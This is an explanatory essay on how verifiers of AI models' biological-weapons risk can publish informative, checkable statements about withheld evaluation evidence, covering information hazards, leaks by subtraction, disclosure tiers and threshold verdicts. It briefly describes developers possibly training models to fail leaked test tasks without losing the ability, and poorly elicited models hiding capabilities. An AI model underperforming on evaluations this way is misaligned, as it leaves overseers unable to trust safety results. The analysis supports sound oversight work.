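# Public statements about withheld evidence on AI and biological weapons: making them informative, checkable and safe

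## What a public attestation is and why the evidence behind it is withheld

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer advanced questions in biology. Companies and governments now test whether these models could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of the evidence from these tests cannot be published, because publishing a question hard enough to detect dangerous knowledge, along with its answer, would spread that knowledge. The public usually sees only a short summary, such as a score, a comparison, a verdict or a statement of confidence.

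A public attestation is a signed statement about evidence that the public cannot see. The verifier is the body that examines the evidence and makes the statement. The developer is the company that built the model, and it cannot be its own verifier. The outside reader is anyone else with a stake in what the evidence shows, such as a legislator, a journalist or a public health official, who has little more than the statement and the verifier's name.

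Even the verifier sees evidence about only part of the risk. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, explains in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026) that the risk is very hard to test from end to end, so testers rely on "snapshots" of where a model might help.

### One evaluation, from the private test to the public sentence

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that tests models for biological risk, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered a final report on 13 November. The public summary came out on 2 December, fifteen days after the release.

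Such work relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. SecureBio tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, with written exams, tasks that required software tools, and about 22 hours of open-ended conversation with three staff scientists. It published percentages, comparisons and a concluding judgment, but withheld the exams.

Verifiers often test a version of a model that the public never gets. Developers add safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests and training that makes the model refuse them, and a model that refuses every dangerous question scores zero even if it could answer correctly. SecureBio therefore tested GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards, with the outer filters off, and in an unreleased form with no biological safeguards.

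Testers must also work to draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. NAAIMES, a ten-member network of government AI institutes, warns in its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without effective elicitation an evaluation can badly misjudge what a model can do. The risk is greatest for an inability claim, meaning a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the claim rests on the model's failures, and a model can fail because testers prompted it badly. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, the developer suggested ways to get the best performance while the verifier kept control of the method.

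Whether a score is alarming depends on the baseline, the performance the verifier compares it with. SecureBio uses earlier models and human specialists, with the caveat that a specialist often answers only part of an exam. Studies of uplift use another baseline. They measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, usually internet search. These studies need human volunteers and are slow. The first randomised trial in a working laboratory appeared only in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some developers also define in advance a level of capability that would require them to add protections. A statement about whether a model has reached that level is a threshold judgment.

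SecureBio's one-sentence summary of GPT-6.2 Astra's capability was that the model remained highly capable, with "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". The summary is based on a longer technical report, which is based in turn on the questions and transcripts. SecureBio also disclosed that an early version with the outer filters off had rarely refused the requests in one hazardous benchmark. It told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused all of them. The public cannot rerun that comparison because neither version is on sale.

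SecureBio is one of several bodies that publish such statements in late 2026. Since the autumn it has also posted repeated measurements of how released models handle hazardous and harmless biology prompts, introduced in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). RAND reports on models that anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, made a public statement on models and biology in December 2025. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* names UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as testing partners. Developers publish their own findings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. The GPT-6.2 card covers biology on pages 7 to 22 (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). A system card is not strictly an attestation, since the developer vouches for itself, but its readers cannot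 see the withheld evidence either, and they have one fewer party to trust.

### Misuse, contamination and commercial secrecy

The most direct official guidance on what to withhold comes from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* around the time of the 2026 NAAIMES meeting in Seoul. The post appeared on the website of ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as a case for maximum transparency. The post sets openness as the default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. The limits include statistical uncertainty. In the post's example, a score of 83 on 100 questions is compatible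 with anything from 74% to 89%.

Despite that default, ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators may have to withhold: datasets with safety-critical content, lessons from adversarial testing (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) that would help an attacker, and test sets that might leak into training data. The first two are listed because they could be misused. The list omits commercial secrecy, although that also affects what verifiers can publish. Earlier in 2026, UK AISI reported that the network still considered what to share an open question.

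The clearest reason to withhold evidence is that it could be misused. A dataset that measures dangerous knowledge has to contain some of it. Specialists use the term "information hazard" for true information that does harm when it spreads. SecureBio identifies such information by checking material against its own list of prompts that models should refuse, by consulting people in universities, civil society and government, or both. The risk of misuse justifies withholding the content and anything from which a reader could infer it, but not other facts about the content. ISED wants evaluators to publish how they built and validated a dataset, with metadata and possibly synthetic examples in place of the real questions. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need may still see the material, and a developer may need detailed findings to fix its model.

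Contamination is a reason to withhold questions from any test, even one on a harmless subject such as spelling. Once questions are public, they can end up in the text on which developers train later models, and those models then score well because they were trained on the questions. ISED recommends withholding part of every test set and comparing scores on the withheld and published parts. It doesn't specify how large the withheld part should be, but only a large one helps much, since developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. OpenAI tried to avoid contamination in another way in one of its exploratory biology tests. According to Turner, it collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so they were very unlikely to be in a model's training data.

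Leaked questions could distort tests for dangerous abilities in either direction. They make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, but a developer that knew the tasks could also train a model to do badly on those tasks alone without reducing the underlying ability. SecureBio guards against both by forbidding developers to train on its evaluations, keeping some tasks from every outside party and reporting only summary statistics, so that a developer cannot single out particular tasks. Preventing misuse is a reason to show the developer exactly where its model gave dangerous help, while avoiding contamination is a reason to show it as little as possible.

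Commercial secrecy protects the developer's property under terms set by contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample clauses are broad. One makes confidential the outputs of any model that is unreleased when the tester proposes to publish, and anything the tester created or discovered by using that model. Once a version is released, the clause no longer covers results on it, but a version without safeguards may never be released, so publishing results from it would still require OpenAI's permission. Another clause ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

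Developers may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it gives them no authority to remove results because they are unfavourable. Outsiders cannot easily judge how that rule fits with a developer's right of approval, since OpenAI calls its clauses illustrative and SecureBio's own agreement may differ. The GPT-6.2 Astra report is some evidence that approval does not work as a veto, because it disclosed the missing refusals. But OpenAI had already corrected that fault, and disclosing an uncorrected one would be a harder test.

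Readers should know why each item was withheld, because each reason calls for a different follow-up. Suppose a verifier withholds its transcripts because they are hazardous, the wording of some harmless tasks because it still uses them, and the name of an earlier model version it tested because the developer wants it kept secret. Readers could ask whether a vetted expert has seen the transcripts, request the tasks once the verifier stops using them, and ask when the developer's claim to secrecy expires. If the verifier said only that details were "withheld for security reasons", readers could not tell these reasons apart and might mistake a commercial preference for a public danger. SecureBio promises to say whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, but its published principles do not commit it to giving a reason for each one.

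### An invented verifier and three tests for its statements

Suppose a verifier holds 200 private tasks in four groups of 50. The tasks could be puzzles, since their subject does not matter here.

| Group | Tasks | Model solves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 38 |
| C | 50 | 31 |
| D | 50 | 15 |
| All | 200 | 124 |

The model solves 62% of the 200 tasks, and the median specialist solves 45%. The verifier has also run a trial with 80 novices, using a harmless stand-in task because giving them the real one would be irresponsible. Of the 40 novices who worked with the model, 10 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 40 who had only internet search.

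The verifier could use this evidence to publish a verdict, a score, a comparison or an account of its method. Each can be judged by how much readers learn from it, what outsiders can check now or later, and what withheld information it reveals.

A statement is informative to the extent that the verifier would have written something else if the facts had been different. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the verifier would publish "we found no serious cause for concern" about 9 in 10 safe models and 6 in 10 dangerous ones. Reading that statement should raise the reader's probability that the model is safe from 50% to 60%. If the verifier would publish it about only 1 in 10 dangerous models, the probability should rise to 90%. The wording is the same in both cases, and an outside reader seldom knows how often the verifier would use it about a dangerous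 model.

On the day of publication, anyone can add up the four groups, check whether the verifier has declared its funding, or try the released model on public questions. Other checks have to wait until the verifier retires its tasks, a second verifier reports, or events confirm the statement. Outsiders cannot yet confirm a claim such as "The model solved 124 of 200 tasks", but it could be shown to be false if the tasks and transcripts are ever released. Almost nothing could disprove a claim as vague as "The model's abilities remain limited".

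The total of 124 is of little use to someone with bad intentions. A breakdown by the four labelled groups would show that person where the model is and isn't dependable, and would show the developer which tasks to train on. A careful outsider would most want the same breakdown, because an average poorly describes a model that solves 80% of one group and 30% of another.

The verifier also chooses which results to put first. It could write that the model solved 34 more tasks than the median specialist, or that only four more novices out of forty succeeded with the model than with a search engine. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who sees only the first will probably be alarmed, while one who sees only the second may well be calm.

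## How a public statement can give away what it is meant to protect

The invented verifier could publish any of its figures without publishing any tasks, and some of those figures would still help a malicious reader. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified such risks by the form in which information travels. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person could work out alone, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public. A signalling hazard comes from what a message, or the decision to send it, reveals about the sender. Bostrom also lists template hazards, in which people imitate a bad example, and evocation hazards, in which a vivid account has effects that a dry one would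 not.

A verifier that withholds its tasks and transcripts removes the data hazard and most of the idea hazard. Attention and signalling hazards are harder to deal with, because a sentence can create them without any technical content.

### Attention and the choice of a model

Bostrom points out that when defenders focus public discussion on their own greatest weaknesses, they shorten an attacker's search through countless possible methods. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, mention two cases in which governments seem to have provoked the interest they feared. The Geneva protocols against biological weapons suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and Japan went on to develop and use its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. Lewis and colleagues take both accounts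 from other writers and give them a sentence each, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. If the accounts are right, a public statement can do harm without conveying any technical information.

A public statement that AI models are good at biology adds little risk, because journalists and developers have said so for years. A statement adds more risk if it names the branch of biology in which a model does best, or the kind of help that most surprised the testers.

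Concealment can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn in particular against late secrecy, because a public dispute over whether to release something shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. On a smaller scale, a verifier that publishes nineteen scores and redacts the twentieth draws attention to the hidden one. It would do better not to publish that kind of score from the start.

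Comparisons between models carry a different risk. Suppose the invented verifier tests five models that are on sale and ranks them. The ranking would show legislators which developer has work to do, but it would also show a would-be misuser which subscription to buy. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to an attention hazard than to signalling, a word he reserves for what a message reveals about its sender.

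How much a ranking gives away depends on whether readers can get the model in the state the verifier tested. SecureBio disclosed that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had rarely refused hazardous requests, but nobody could buy that version. The same disclosure about a model that anyone can download would be more dangerous, because the developer could not recall the copies. What the verifier ranks also matters. A ranking of ability with the safeguards off is of limited use to a customer who can only use the models with safeguards on, but a ranking by how rarely each model refuses would help that customer choose the one most likely to answer a hazardous request.

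### Subtraction and the mosaic effect

The mosaic effect occurs when disclosures that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive in combination. The idea comes from intelligence work, and American courts have encountered it mainly in disputes over secrecy. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes the legal scholar David Pozen's definition, in which scattered items of little or no use to their possessor become significant when combined. According to the article, the US government has relied on the theory increasingly since 2001 to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request official documents.

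The invented verifier can give away protected information through two statements taken together. In its spring report, it writes that the model solved 124 of 200 tasks. In the autumn it drops the fourth group of tasks, perhaps because they are out of date, and reports that the same model solved 109 of the remaining 150. Anyone can subtract to find that the model solved 15 of the 50 tasks in the dropped group. Neither report gave a score for any group, yet readers now know that the model is weak in one area and solves about 73% of the other tasks.

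Each further breakdown leaks more information by ruling out possibilities that the earlier figures left open. Suppose readers know there are four groups of 50 tasks. The table shows how many sets of four group scores remain consistent with what the verifier has published.

| Published so far | Sets of group scores that still fit |
|---|---|
| 124 of 200 on all groups | 65,975 |
| and 109 of 150 without group D | 903 |
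| and 78 of 100 on groups A and B | 23 |
| and 40 of 50 on group A | 1 |

The last figure looks no more dangerous than the first, so a verifier that judges each release on its own could reasonably approve all four. It would then have published the complete breakdown it had decided to withhold.

A single total can reveal roughly how each group scored if it is very high. Had the model solved 190 of the 200 tasks, no group could have scored below 40 out of 50. Rounding to the nearest per cent may hide little. If the verifier had published 62% and 73% instead of the counts, readers could still work out that the model solved between 13 and 15 tasks in the fourth group. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent would widen that range to between 0 and 31, which would protect the group score but make the published results less precise for everyone.

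The details that give away protected information may come from different organizations. For example, a developer may put a subtotal in its system card, and a second verifier may use some of the same tasks. A score of "fifteen of 50 in group D" is of little use to an outsider who does not know what group D covers, but the outsider may learn this from a note on method that names the subject the verifier dropped. The score and the subject should therefore not both become public.

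Statistical offices have long faced this problem with tables about small numbers of firms. When they hide one cell, they usually hide a second so that nobody can recover the first by subtraction. A verifier can do the equivalent by listing every published figure about its tasks and working out what a new figure would reveal when combined with them. A simpler rule is never to report the same model on two overlapping sets of tasks, but this can prevent readers from comparing this year's model with last year's. That comparison requires scores for both models on the same tasks. If the set has shrunk, the verifier has to rescore last year's model on the remaining tasks, and publishing that score makes subtraction possible.

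### When a missing score announces the result

A verifier can also give away a result by not publishing it. Bostrom describes a related problem in the market for used cars. Owners of bad cars are more eager to sell than owners of good ones, so buyers suspect every car on offer. Similarly, if verifiers publish scores only when the scores are reassuring, readers will correctly assume the worst about any model without a published score.

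Suppose that one model in five would alarm the verifier, and that it publishes scores for all the others. Readers can then be certain that a missing score is alarming. If the verifier also fails to publish one reassuring score in ten, because of a contract or a deadline, the probability that a missing score is alarming is still 71%. The verifier would have to withhold half of the reassuring scores, which are harmless to publish, to bring that probability down to 33%.

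Saying nothing about a test gives nothing away if nobody knows that it took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside assessors who work within AI companies, sets out a range of disclosure options, starting with revealing nothing, not even that a review happened. That option carries the least risk of exposing a vulnerability, but outsiders cannot tell whether the results they see are all the results or a favourable selection. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting on AI tests, calls this the "file-drawer" risk and includes a question for evaluators about whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the outcome.

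Companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risk unless those who disclose it have some legal protection, according to participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Contracts can also make it easier to stay silent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication, not just redact the findings, which could make developers more willing to take part. But if the public knew about the review, a developer that used the clause would reveal that it disliked the findings. This is signalling in Bostrom's sense, since the choice to stay silent reveals something about the developer.

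A verifier can instead say that it is withholding something and why. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. At one level, researchers immediately register a restriction and the reason for it, then release the material when the risk has fallen. Whether this gives away the result depends on the reason. "We never publish scores by group" is true however the model performed, so it reveals nothing about the result. But saying "These scores are too sensitive to publish on this occasion" effectively tells readers that the result was alarming.

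### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts the information from a biological evaluation by who should receive it. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard. The tier of some items may change with the evaluation's result.

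| Tier | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, outline of methods, participants' background, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations; *models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings* |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed methods; *full accounts of who might do harm and how, detailed interpretation of results, techniques used to enhance the model* |
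| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Training data, private test sets; *specific vulnerabilities* |

The public tier has eleven items, and the Forum even wants reports on benchmarks to include a sample question with any hazardous detail removed. But the four items in italics are the ones a reader most needs to know how a particular model did, and evaluators could have written most of the rest before the test began. Canada's ISED, by contrast, includes the exact model among the minimum facts that evaluators should always state.

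The Forum's guidance on naming models can also conflict. Its brief recommends that reports name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help fix the problem, even though naming it may increase the hazard. But it also advises against naming the tested model if the results point to an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a publicly available model with such a vulnerability. For the vulnerability itself, the Forum recommends wider disclosure once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months.

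The Forum reports that "some experts" argue for more openness about inability claims, which say that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The results behind these claims contain less that could help an attacker, and outsiders have more need to examine them because developers use the claims to argue that a model is safe to release. But when a model has crossed a capability threshold, the evaluators may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish little more than an overall level of risk.

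The second argument for openness is stronger, because the first assumes that the inability claim is true, which is the point in dispute. If the testers prompted the model badly, they might publish details of tasks that it can perform. Hazardous questions and answers also remain hazardous when a model answers incorrectly. An inability claim therefore justifies more openness about methods, counts and the testers' effort, but not about the content of the tasks.

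Readers who know the Forum's rules can infer the result from the length of the document, because a detailed report suggests a safe model and a brief one suggests a dangerous model. This does no harm if the evaluators have published the overall risk level anyway. Leaving out a single item that usually appears does more harm. If a verifier normally prints one sample task from each of its four groups and this time prints only three, readers know which group to investigate.

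### Fixing what to publish before the result is known

Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding how to handle hazardous information before the work produces it, rather than when publication is near. A verifier could go further and draft a template for its public statement before running the first test. The invented verifier might commit to reporting the model and version, the total out of 200, the specialists' median score and the result of its trial with novices. It would then fill in whatever numbers it obtained. Readers could infer nothing from the statement's existence or length, and the developer could not bargain over which findings to include once it had seen them.

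A form of statement fixed in advance has to be safe to publish under the worst result, so it will be less detailed than necessary under most others. Even a total score may reveal too much. If a model solved 180 of 200 tasks split into four groups of 50, it must have solved at least 30 in every group. The verifier may therefore prefer to commit to publishing broad bands instead of exact totals. No form can anticipate a specific flaw that attackers could exploit on the day of publication, so the verifier also needs the power to delay publication, preferably with a time limit agreed beforehand.

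The Forum's flexibility can be combined with a fixed form if any extra detail depends only on what the fixed part has already disclosed. Suppose the form always places a model in a low, middle or high band, and the verifier adds its method of analysis and some sample tasks only for models in the low band. A reader who finds no sample tasks learns only that the model is not in the low band, which they already know from the stated band. But if the verifier also left out the sample tasks for the most worrying models in the low band, the omission would reveal that a model was one of them.

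Outsiders must be able to confirm that the form came first, so the verifier can publish it before testing starts. If the plan is sensitive, *Evaluation Cards* mentions publishing a hash, a short code computed from the hidden document that lets people check later whether anyone has altered the document.

For verdicts and total scores, fixing the form of the public statement in advance seems clearly better than deciding it after the result is known. The case for deciding afterwards is strongest for specific vulnerabilities, where the harm from disclosure is concrete and the developer can often repair the fault.

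### RAND's framework for disclosure decisions

Deciding early is also the main idea of *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a technical note that has not been peer reviewed. RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, wrote it for its own research. The framework divides the assessment into two forms. The lead researcher completes the first with the project proposal, typically in under 30 minutes. It covers what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, and what benefits the world would lose if the researchers withheld it. The second takes about an hour and is due within eight weeks of the start and no later than the project's midpoint, when the team has a better idea of what it is finding. Before publication, the team completes both forms again, and reviewers compare the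 answers with the earlier ones.

The second form gives scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the consequences. The likelihood scale adapts the probability terms that American intelligence agencies use. A five-by-five grid then assigns the project to a risk group.

At low risk, the research proceeds without restriction. At intermediate risk, the team publishes its results but leaves out hazardous parts, such as the methodology or sensitive datasets. At high risk, it shares results only with selected people who need them, and at critical risk, it does not do the research. In the worked example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 give intermediate risk. An independent review body may advise on hard cases, but the center's leadership makes the decision.

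Atanda and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the grid, which puts a likelihood of 0.01% in the same row as one of 1%, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They advise taking special care with unlikely but very severe events and calculating expected harm directly where possible. Most questions about AI and biological weapons concern such events, so a verifier that used the framework would be relying on its least dependable part.

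Verifiers would have to adapt the RAND framework in other ways. RAND designed it for researchers deciding how to handle their own findings, and in laboratory work the method may be the most hazardous part. In an attestation, a summary of the method is usually harmless, and readers can hardly judge the result without it. The framework also assesses one project at a time, whereas subtraction works across projects. And because the framework's outcome depends on what the team found, silence at the end of a project sends the signal described above. The note suggests that institutions consider publishing anonymised case summaries or aggregate figures on their reviews. Such figures would at least let outsiders see how often the center withholds something.

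### The objection that secrecy protects weak work

Some people who work on biosecurity think their colleagues worry too much about these hazards. The anonymous experts in 80,000 Hours' *How can we manage infohazards in biosecurity?* disagree with one another. One wants to limit secrecy so that people can solve problems better, another thinks more open discussion of threats would reduce risk, and a third stresses sensitive handling for the sake of diplomacy. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away thinking that biological weapons are hard to make and that near-term AI may change this less than people expect. If an attacker faces many separate obstacles, learning that a model solved 15 tasks out of 50 probably helps them little.

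Lewis and colleagues compare hazardous information to a piece of a puzzle. It is less dangerous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and most dangerous when it is the hardest piece to find. A group score is rarely the hardest piece. They also argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But they add that information clarifying the size of a hazard is very valuable, and an attestation is meant to provide this. By this reasoning, the danger of a leaked group score can justify publishing coarser figures, but it cannot justify publishing nothing.

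The accusation that secrecy protects weak work is more serious. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, concedes that restrictions on information have often served special interests and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical. The mosaic theory is especially easy to misuse, since almost any fact might be the missing piece of something. Jameel Jaffer observes in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that it is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen had made a similar complaint in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005, and WNYC Studios introduced him as arguing that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse.

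Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which caution delayed the correction of a mistake even though everyone acted in good faith. In 2013 researchers reported a new variety of a known toxin that existing treatments did not neutralise, and with the journal's agreement they withheld its genetic details. That limited the number of groups that could work on a remedy. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted both the claim that the variety was new and the claim that existing treatments did not work against it. Giving a few competent outsiders access was enough to correct the mistake without full publication.

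*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) applies the same remedy to papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors who cannot safely release their evidence would show it to a qualified confidential panel, much as ethics boards examine patients' records without publishing them. If no panel can review the evidence, the paper could still appear with a visible label marking its claim as limited.

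A similar test can apply when a verifier withholds a figure because of the mosaic effect. The verifier should be able to show a trusted outsider which published figures could be combined with it and what the combination would reveal. In the invented case, one subtraction is enough to show this. A verifier that cannot identify those published figures has not yet given a reason for withholding the figure.

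## Statements that a model is above or below a threshold

A verifier worried about subtraction can leave out the figures and publish only a threshold judgment. The best-documented examples come from developers judging their own models. These are not attestations, but a verifier using this format will face the same problems. OpenAI assigns its models to levels. In biology, High is roughly the level at which a model gives real help to people with basic training who want to make a known weapon. Critical, the level above, mainly concerns help with new weapons.

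Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, named after "chemical and biological". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon from start to finish.

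### Four statements that readers take for two

Developers have given four answers to whether a model has crossed a threshold: crossed, not crossed, cannot be ruled out, and treated as crossed. Most readers interpret the answer as yes or no.

The closest thing to a plain statement that a model has crossed a threshold is in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June for a model that only approved life-science organisations can use. OpenAI writes in the introduction that its biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability while falling below the threshold for Critical". Later, it writes that it is "treating this launch as High capability". The first phrase describes the evidence and the second describes the company's decision, but a reader could easily take them for the same claim.

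Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) explains that expert testers found the same weaknesses as in an earlier model. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research by relying on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without relevant expertise did not notice.

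In May 2025, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of uplift that its policy then called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). A press report reproduced on Longterm Wiki describes that threshold as a substantial increase in the ability of people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The test results were too high to show that the model was safe but too weak to prove that it was dangerous, so "cannot be ruled out" describes the limits of the tests as much as the model.

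Anthropic then released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, treating the model as above the threshold without claiming that it was. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The precaution has since become routine. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI says it is "continuing to treat" its new model as High. The card also sets a cutoff score for each of seven biology tests, such as the score of a typical expert. GPT-5.5 scored below the cutoff on at least five of them if refusals count as failures. On one design task, the model scored 0.4%, while OpenAI had proposed 50% as the level of concern. The High label therefore records a decision to keep the safeguards on rather than a summary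 of the test results.

"Cannot be ruled out" and "treated as crossed" often go together, but a developer could fail to rule out a danger and release the model anyway, or apply safeguards without testing much. Anthropic acknowledges that once adequate safeguards are in place, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because less depends on the answer. That is a sensible use of testers' time, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence.

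Secondhand accounts usually omit these distinctions. *Anthropic’s CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, a short online commentary from gentic.news, lists as a key fact that Anthropic concluded Mythos 5 "met CB-1". Anthropic had written that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it therefore treats Mythos 5 as though it does.

The invented verifier would face the same choice of words. Suppose it sets its threshold at 130 of its 200 tasks, or 65%. The model solved 124, so it is below the threshold. But the 200 tasks are only a sample of those the verifier might have chosen, and a score of 124 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 55% to 69%. The verifier could therefore defend either "not crossed" or "cannot be ruled out" as a description of the score.

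### How far a "below" verdict should move a reader

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a verdict should change their belief that a model is above the threshold. The answer depends on how likely they thought this was before the verdict, how often the test misses models above the threshold, and how often it wrongly flags models below it.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are above a threshold, and a test wrongly flags 5% of the 700 that are below it. The test then correctly classifies 665 models as below. If it also misses 20% of the models above the threshold, it wrongly classifies 60 of them as below. The chance that a model classified as below is actually above the threshold is therefore 60 out of 725, or about 8%, compared with 30% before the test. If the test misses half of the models above the threshold, the chance is 150 out of 815, or about 18%.

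| Capable models that the test misses | Chance that a "below" model is above, from a prior of 30% | The same, from a prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 8% | 24% |
| Half | 18% | 44% |
| 4 in 5 | 27% | 56% |

How informative a "below" verdict is depends almost entirely on the miss rate. Increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would raise the 18% only to 21%. Yet a verdict alone does not include a miss rate, and developers may not know theirs, because to measure it they would need models whose true abilities they had established in some other way.

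Poor elicitation is a common reason for misses, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. Refusals can also cause misses. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, has the same weights (the numbers that fix how a model behaves) as OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions in a private test of hazardous knowledge and answered 78.3% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Because the weights are the same, the 15-point gap presumably comes from fewer refusals rather than greater knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6's score is below 80%, OpenAI's indicative threshold for High on this test. It passes, with 85.0%, if every refusal counts as a correct answer, an adjustment OpenAI makes to avoid underestimating a model.

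The miss rate also depends on how far a model is above the threshold. A test that reliably catches a model far above it may miss one that is just above it. A "below" verdict is therefore good evidence that a model is not far above the threshold, but much weaker evidence that it is not slightly above. The prior also rises as models improve, because a reader has more reason to expect that the next generation will be above the threshold, and the last column of the table becomes the relevant one.

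A second opinion helps if it is independent. With a test that misses half of the capable models, a second "below" verdict from a verifier who makes unrelated mistakes would cut the chance that the model is capable from 18% to 11%. If the second verifier reuses the first one's tasks and prompts, it will tend to miss the same models, and its verdict should barely change the reader's estimate.

"Cannot be ruled out" can go into the same calculation. The rates in the next table are invented, and the prior is again 30%.

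| Verdict | How often a model above the line gets it | How often a model below the line gets it | Chance that the model is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| Cannot be ruled out | 50% | 28% | 43% |
| Not crossed | 10% | 70% | 6% |

Suppose a developer applies its safeguards in the first two cases and announces only that it is "treating the model as above the threshold". The chance that the model is above the threshold is then 56%, but a reader who takes the announcement to mean "crossed" will think it is 90%.

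Even the 56% will shrink over time. Anthropic now treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small, fast Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Readers learn nothing about a particular model from a statement that its developer would make about every model it releases.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the CB-2 line

Anthropic released one new model in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which went to a small group of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic writes in the card that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and also that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold.

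The two statements are consistent because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. To meet the threshold, a model has to replace world-leading specialists across a whole project. Making a team that already has experts faster and more likely to succeed does not count, however large the improvement. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 probably gives this kind of help to expert teams developing novel weapons. A government with a weapons programme might therefore gain a great deal from a model that is below the threshold.

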